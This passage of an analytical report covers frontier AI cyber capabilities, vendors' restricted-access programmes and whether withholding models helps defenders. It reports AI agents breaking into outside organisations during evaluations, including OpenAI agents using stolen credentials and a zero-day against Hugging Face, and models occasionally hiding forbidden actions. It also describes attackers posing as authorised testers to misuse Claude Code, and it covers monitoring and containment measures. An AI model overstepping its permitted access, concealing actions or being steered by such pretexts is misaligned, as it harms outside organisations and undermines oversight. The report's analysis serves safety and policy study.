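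The decision that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to check. In the jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the announcement did not give one. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether 91.5% was well above the minimum or barely met it, or whether this test had a minimum at all.

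### The burden of proof

The phrase "cannot rule out" means that when the evidence is unclear, OpenAI must take precautions until it can show that a model is not Critical. Some of these precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for proof that a model is Critical would leave some dangerous models without extra protection.

The better standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of H if the model is dangerous, which has probability p. The precautions are worth taking when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. If the possible loss is 20 times the cost of the precautions, it makes sense to act when the chance of danger is above 5%, rather than wait until danger is more likely than not.

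OpenAI used the cautious standard for temporary measures, then looked for stronger evidence before making the formal designation. This makes sense because a pause of a few weeks is less disruptive than a permanent restriction and gives testers time to learn more. It also fits the framework, under which OpenAI should start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and should treat any test result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

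The cautious standard becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic had this problem with a threshold for automated AI research in an earlier version of its policy. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The same may happen with cyber tests. If strong models reach the maximum score on most of them, developers will be unable to rule out Critical capability for any of these models, and release decisions will depend almost entirely on safeguards.

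### Rules and judgements

Anthropic decided what to do with Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do, whereas OpenAI applied to Astra a threshold it had written more than a year earlier. Anthropic was the stricter of the two, keeping all of Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released Astra two days after calling it Critical. The models differed and OpenAI had spent several more months working on safeguards, so this is not a fair comparison of the two approaches. Still, it shows that a threshold can make a company examine a danger without determining how much the company will restrict the model.

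The main advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can compare it with what the company does. People can ask whether OpenAI halted development, and whether it updated its framework in time, only because it had published a commitment to halt and an expectation that it would update the framework. Anthropic had no written cyber threshold, so no one could have accused it of ignoring one if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

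But a rule works only for dangers that its writers foresee. Anthropic had prepared for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but it withheld a model because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Its policy allowed this but didn't require it, so Anthropic can also reverse the decision without breaking any commitment. A company could get some of the benefits of both rules and discretion by staying free to add restrictions while committing in advance to the conditions for lifting them.

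### Whether companies can judge themselves

Both companies decide for themselves how dangerous their models are, and critics have long suspected them of exaggerating. A model described as too powerful to release attracts attention and may impress customers and investors. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion from investors in its stock-market debut on 19 November, according to KTVU.

The companies reply that caution is expensive. Scripps News reports that Amodei's essay of 30 November described the setbacks in launching models as "costly delays". According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei also argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. OpenAI reports that securing its research has caused great cost and delay, and estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed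 to run it. These are the companies' own accounts, but OpenAI's pauses did interrupt work on its most important products, which a company seems unlikely to do only for publicity.

The charge that developers exaggerate these dangerous skills for publicity is a weak argument that the skills are not real. A company can gain publicity from a true claim, and some of the evidence comes from people other than the developers. Software maintainers have patched flaws that Mythos Preview found, and AISI and Irregular have run their own tests of the models.

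Letting a company judge itself is a more serious problem when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A developer usually earns more from a model it can sell widely, so it has a reason to be satisfied too early. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for lacking accountability. The paper also points out that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not define what is sufficient, so the standard would fit any level of danger. OpenAI may ask outside experts to test a model or its safeguards, but its own leaders make the final decision.

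Anthropic's arrangements have a similar limit. Its policy automatically requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. A dangerous cyber capability does not automatically trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request other reviews. Anthropic argues that outside bodies should probably judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety. Amodei has gone further and called for regulators who could block both releases and internal use. Such regulators would do more to answer the objection than a company's statements about what it has given up by being cautious.

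### The Hugging Face incident

A model withheld from the public can still do harm during its developer's own tests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents were responsible. The agents, which included a model OpenAI had not released, had been running the ExploitGym test and had used stolen credentials and a zero-day vulnerability on Hugging Face's servers.

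OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its most capable models and on their reinforcement learning, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It did not always apply the same monitoring to other training and tests in which models used tools. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If that is correct, OpenAI protected outsiders better from its customers' use of a model than from its own tests. Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards, but they then need other ways to contain the model.

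After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume gradually under stricter controls. It put multiple barriers between risky work and the internet, so that breaking through one should not be enough to get out. It also expanded its monitoring, and detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

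OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the activity is detected, which might be long enough to damage a weakly defended system, so the technical barriers have to contain the agent in the meantime.

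OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, in which models received the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with decoys they could attack instead of solving the task. Without the safeguards used in public products, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. These results are encouraging, but the decoy test imitates an incident OpenAI already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation its developers had not anticipated.

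Anthropic and Google had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google's Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into two more with credentials it found in a public repository. Three organisations in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but a developer that runs that many tests can still cause real break-ins.

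### Internal use and the November delay

A company can also make constant use of a model it withholds from the public. Anthropic says its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The company considered whether the model might tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage its infrastructure, its first such review. It judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic had seen rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases where they seemed to deliberately hide having done so.

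The measures Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 partly address these internal risks. The six-week delay applies only to the training of Anthropic's next model, and is separate from the pause in general releases and the limit on employees' use of one model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay to training. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models' weights from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues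 were, but it suggests how much work a company may need to do to keep a withheld model from being stolen.

Delaying training has an advantage over delaying release, because a company cannot lose control of a model that does not exist yet. It also requires outsiders to trust the company more. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, a judgment that Anthropic alone will make.

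Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses newly trained models to help develop more powerful ones, so that researchers can examine them first. Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry.

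## Who gets access to a restricted model

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually still lets some outsiders use it, and must choose them. It cannot rely on what users say about themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) describes how the attackers got Claude Code to do most of the work by presenting it as authorised defensive testing. Restricted access therefore adds checks on the person and the organisation behind a request.

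### How restricted access works

Applicants must first show who they are and what they want the model for. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals show a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Teams that test systems by attacking them also need evidence of competence, such as professional certifications, published research or public credit for finding a flaw.

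Approval covers only certain work on certain systems. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require users to have permission to test a system they do not own. Anthropic bans everyone from some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's contract terms forbid customers from sharing their login details or selling access, and require them to report any suspected unauthorised use immediately.

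Someone who steals a vetted user's account could misuse the model, so the companies also set security requirements. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts in its programme since 1 September. Anthropic's basic tier requires multi-factor authentication, and at least every seven days organisations must replace the keys that their programs use to reach the model. For offensive testing, Anthropic also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic's software can check when a key expires, but Anthropic relies largely on the organisation's word for the background checks.

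OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep records of what these users do to look for misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* points out that OpenAI can see which flaws researchers are studying, and that anyone who stole its logs would have a guide to unpatched systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control, and it already exempts some customers from retention.

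Either company can withdraw access at its own discretion, and OpenAI can do so without a refund. OpenAI acknowledges that vetting will not prevent all misuse. An identity check can't show what people will do once they are approved, so the companies still need to monitor them.

### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with 12 launch partners. Besides Anthropic itself, they were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own code and open-source code. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits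 and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

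In August, Anthropic began letting enterprise customers without direct access to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, use it to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because the greatest risk comes from a malicious user who can steer the model. Anthropic also began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

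The Cyber Verification Program started in April as a free programme for professionals whose legitimate work was repeatedly blocked by the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. It had a single level of access until 6 October, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
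| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

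All three tiers give access to the same models: Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tiers differ in which requests the safeguards allow. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 to confirm a flaw, but needs to join an organisation with a higher tier to develop an attack with the model.

Members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models. New applicants face a stricter test, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for that tier, and Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most infrastructure operators. A power company that joined Glasswing in June may therefore have more access than a similar company that applies now.

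### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI was planning restricted access before Glasswing existed. In December 2025, it intended to let only known partners use its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that a company called Persona processed the photos. Verified users got fewer refusals.

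On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For users in the highest tiers, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Three weeks later, OpenAI was more selective with the next such model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure, and recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals to most other teams.

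OpenAI then brought Trusted Access into Daybreak, its range of security products. Since 10 August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red is for finding and exploiting flaws with permission. Unlike Anthropic's tiers, the two give access to different models. According to OpenAI, the arrangement at the end of November was as follows:

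| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
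| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue 2%, and ordinary Sol 1.5%. Blue is meant to exclude requests of this kind, so the figures don't measure how well it works for reviewing code. They do show that a researcher who needs to prove a flaw by exploiting it would gain almost nothing from Blue over ordinary Sol.

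OpenAI has also narrowed who can apply for Red. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, released it to selected Red customers on 5 November, and said it would extend access to the rest over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

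### Google's Fairwind Program

Google announced its own programme, Fairwind, on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. At launch, it had more than 650 partners and offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap security model. According to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*, members may give access only to their internal security teams and must use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

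Google is giving Fairwind members its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, before ordinary customers get it, and the members' version has no cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The public version will have guardrails, which Google is still adjusting with help from early testers.

### Who should choose

Anthropic's argument for starting with a small group was that a few companies and foundations maintain code that runs on an enormous number of machines. When they fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix, so a hospital could benefit from Mythos Preview without using it. Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the most important fixes made before then. Mythos Preview's safeguards were still unreliable,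 so each additional user would have increased the risk of misuse.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Developers should therefore set clear criteria, check identities and automate as much of the decision as possible, so that small defenders can qualify alongside large ones. OpenAI did not think safeguards could wait until models reached some future threshold, because attackers were already experimenting with existing ones.

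The disagreement depends partly on where the dangerous flaws are. If most are in widely used software, a few maintainers can fix them for everyone. But a hospital also has custom software, badly configured machines and uninstalled updates, which Apple or the Linux Foundation cannot fix. Anthropic largely accepted this in June, when it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

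The companies' restricted models also differed in capability. The Next Web judged GPT-5.4-Cyber less capable than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, so OpenAI risked less by giving it to thousands of people. OpenAI became more selective with its stronger models. It gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure and GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Anthropic instead widened access from invited partners to individuals, who can apply with a passport and expect an answer in two days.

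In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as adopting selective access, which gives them a say in which defenders have the best tools. Anthropic is now the less restrictive of the two on one point. It lets an individual with basic approval use its strongest Mythos model with fewer restrictions, whereas OpenAI's rules keep GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards in place for an individual with Daybreak Blue. However, Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports OpenAI's November announcement that it was widening early tests of Astra for defensive work through Blue, so some researchers may have more access than the general rules allow.

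OpenAI's criteria also leave more to judgement than its April statement suggested. The company considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which no identity check can measure, and someone at OpenAI still decides who gets to use the strongest tools. Published criteria are better than none because rejected applicants can see what to improve, but outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI applies them fairly without knowing who applied and who was refused.

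Governments also have a role in deciding who gets access. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for other purposes. OpenAI has a separate version of its programme for government defence work, which excludes offensive operations. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also make decisions about access less dependent on a company's commercial interests.

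### Those left out

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, one of the lower tiers, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's own results support part of this complaint. On a test called RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

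However, attackers with open-weight models have so far had weaker tools. British and American government testers assessed one such model, Kimi K3, in July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models averaged about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Researchers are therefore at a disadvantage in work that Blue refuses, but the disadvantage would be much greater if open-weight models caught up.

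Approval can also be quick for those who qualify. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whom Anthropic approved that afternoon. This was one case from the programme's early weeks and may not be typical, and Anthropic now says high demand is delaying its decisions on Red Team Access.

Many maintainers of small open-source projects are volunteers with little time or money. Anthropic lets them apply for Defense Access, but they need a paid plan, and on the cheapest one they must buy extra credits to use Mythos. In August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, beginning with a few large grants. OpenAI had given more than 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning by April. These offers reduce the cost, but maintainers still have to review the reported flaws and fix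 them.

Access also affects competition between security firms. A firm with Anthropic's approval may use the model on its own systems, but needs separate permission to use it for clients. Anthropic allows services in which the firm's staff operate the model, and some products in which customers cannot direct it. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from using the models for clients, but lets approved partners build them into products and services. Its early partners included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. These arrangements bring the models' results to many organisations that would not qualify for access themselves, but they also let established firms sell something that unapproved competitors cannot match.

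Whole countries may be left out too. Gorsky argues that no African government, operator or university is among the organisations admitted to the Mythos programme, and that African states cannot change this through their own decisions because a private American company controls admission. He based his list of early members on disclosures by Anthropic and the press. The absence of African members is hard to verify because Anthropic named only the launch partners in April and did not name the organisations it added in June. It is still plausible, since Anthropic said in June that it wanted to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

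The October programme addresses part of the complaint by letting organisations and individuals apply without an invitation. But where applicants work can still count against them. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) includes among its reasons for refusal the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. An honest university in a country with an intrusive government might be refused on those grounds. Gorsky recommends that African states negotiate with the developers and join existing arrangements for sharing information about threats, since building their own models would take years.

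An admitted organisation can still lose access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic presented Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the US government barred Anthropic from providing the two models to foreign nationals without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the security and technology industries. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by 21 August.

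Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country that relies on a foreign model for its defence can lose access within days, even if the country is an American ally. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share computing resources with their neighbours. They consider this a future danger rather than an immediate one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without a restricted model.

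## Whether withholding gives defenders a useful head start

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first so that they could secure important software before comparable tools reached a wider public, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) explains. This head start protects people only if four things are true:

1. For some months, attackers cannot get an equally capable model or do the same work without one.
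2. Defenders use those months to find flaws that attackers would otherwise have found.
3. Maintainers fix the flaws.
4. Users install the fixes before attackers catch up.

If any one of these fails, most of the benefit disappears. A flaw that a partner has found but nobody has fixed is as dangerous as before. A fix that few people install can even make things worse for everyone else, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

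### How long attackers go without an equal model

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to study. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

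AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran both on "The Last Ones", its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leaders at cyber work, so on this test it was more than seven months behind the strongest closed models. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It also made no special effort to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so their scores may slightly understate their capabilities.

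If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns that its estimate cannot predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open-weight developers may not match it as quickly.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, was an early test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest closed models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in AISI's April tests. If the testers used the same settings, Kimi K3 was roughly level with a closed model five months older. The Decoder also considers Kimi K3's results consistent with AISI's estimate. Irregular's *Assessing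 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 matched the level closed models first reached on CyScenarioBench in early 2026, but that the strongest closed models were still more reliable in long attacks.

The length of the head start also depends on the target. The two institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. AISI had reached nearly the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, so the owners of such networks had less than four months from Anthropic's announcement to prepare. Browser makers had longer, because Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit for any of the browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench.

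Some attackers don't need to wait for an open-weight model. They might steal a closed model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, or get past the safeguards on a public model such as GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on several tests and appeared only weeks later. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is therefore a better guide to what ordinary criminals can do than to what government hackers can do.

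### What the Glasswing partners found

The most detailed evidence on how defenders used their early access comes from public records of software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) analysed 177,104 flaws disclosed between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all came from the CVE list, an international catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier and records the affected product, the date and often the finder.

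For his main estimate, Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026. The firms with access were Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners, plus IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. Other non-Chinese firms were less suitable because some may have been among the roughly 150 unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in June. Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms as a second comparison group but ended that comparison in May.

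His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in disclosures in one group with the change in the other. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. It would give a wrong answer if the groups had been about to diverge anyway, so Mosk looked for signs of this. He found no divergence in the months before the partners had access, and no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had been in April 2025.

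| Firms compared with the Glasswing firms | Period | Estimated rise in disclosures due to access |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 named Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, imaginary launch | October 2024 to September 2025 | None detectable |

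Before the launch, Glasswing firms each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, so a 120% rise means about 36 more. Mosk concludes that the Glasswing firms removed about twice as many latent flaws (present but unnoticed) as they would have if their disclosures had followed the same trend as the excluded firms'.

The 40% estimate covers only the first two months after the launch, so it is weak evidence against this conclusion. In the comparison with Chinese firms, disclosures were also up by only about 27% in the first month and 68% in the second, and the largest increases came later. The firms probably needed time to confirm flaws and prepare fixes before disclosing them. Attackers may have an equally capable model within 4 to 7 months, in which case this delay would use up much of the defenders' lead.

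Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the additional flaws were not trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that a crash can reveal. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not clearing out old reports.

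How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview is less certain. The average firm's own security staff went from finding about 4 of its published flaws a month to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model helped. But this accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, roughly tripled. Many of these researchers were newcomers, perhaps using public AI models, and some of their reports would have arrived without Project Glasswing. The comparison with Chinese firms corrects for this only if newcomers became equally interested in Chinese products.

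Mosk also found signs that software from other firms benefited. He followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese firms, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. These researchers seem to have moved to code where they had less competition when the Glasswing firms began finding more flaws in their own code.

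This indirect benefit is probably small. The 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported fewer flaws in it, but the decline amounts to only about one flaw per researcher every two years. Their reports may also have been falling before the launch. Software from excluded firms still missed the direct benefit. The flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, so people outside China who own these devices lost out too.

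### Whether defenders found the flaws first

Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have used that flaw. Mosk therefore checked two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The comparison is shaky because evidence of attacks on Chinese products usually appears months after disclosure. However, Mosk found a similar fall relative to large non-Chinese firms when he allowed three months instead of one.

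However, the number of exploited flaws did not fall. Of the flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The percentage fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers did not exploit. The study therefore shows that the firms repaired many flaws, but not that the repairs prevented any attacks.

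Mosk argues that it may be too early to see such a benefit. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-day cases a month, so his data rule out a doubling of attacks on them, but not a moderate rise or fall.

The extra disclosures could also have helped attackers. The number of flaws in the Glasswing firms' products with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Security researchers publish much of this code to demonstrate the flaws, but criminals can copy it. Mosk found no evidence that criminals had done so often enough to increase attacks.

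### Whether maintainers can keep up

Mosk found no sign of a bottleneck among the flaws that became public. He used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers and notes when each maker releases a fix. The Glasswing firms did not become slower at releasing fixes, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to their users.

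These records leave out undisclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate of the rise in disclosures comes to about 470 a month for all 13 firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, much longer than the likely head start. The actual time could be shorter, because some of the flaws belong to partners outside his sample, or longer, because partners have continued to search. Mosk suggests that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, may become the main limit.

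Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why a better model does not remove this limit. They divide the cost of an accepted fix into four parts:

cost per accepted fix = (generating reports + validating them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

A model makes vulnerability reports much easier to generate. Someone still has to validate each one, so that work grows with the number of reports, and maintainers have to review and release each genuine fix. If many reports are wrong, each useful fix requires more validation work. A model can reduce some of this work by including a suggested patch and a test that reproduces the flaw, but a maintainer still has to check that the patch does not break something else.

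Well-funded maintainers can manage a large increase in bug reports. For version 150 of the Firefox browser, Mozilla reported 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had identified, 180 of them rated high severity. In April, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla had built its AI bug search on an existing system that ran automated tests, removed duplicate reports, and checked and released patches. They expect the labour shortage to be worst in open-source software, where AI can rapidly multiply reports without a matching increase in the funding and time to review them.

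The US government has tried to make the reports more manageable. In July it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that verifies AI-assisted findings, decides which are most urgent and passes them to the organisations affected. The government did not say in the announcement how quickly anyone had fixed the flaws.

By autumn the volume of serious flaws had become a problem for defenders more widely. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. Lambert reads this as a sign that defenders were putting more people and resources into repairs. That may be right, but tired responders can also miss things, and organisations without early access have to install the same fixes.

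### Whether users install the fixes

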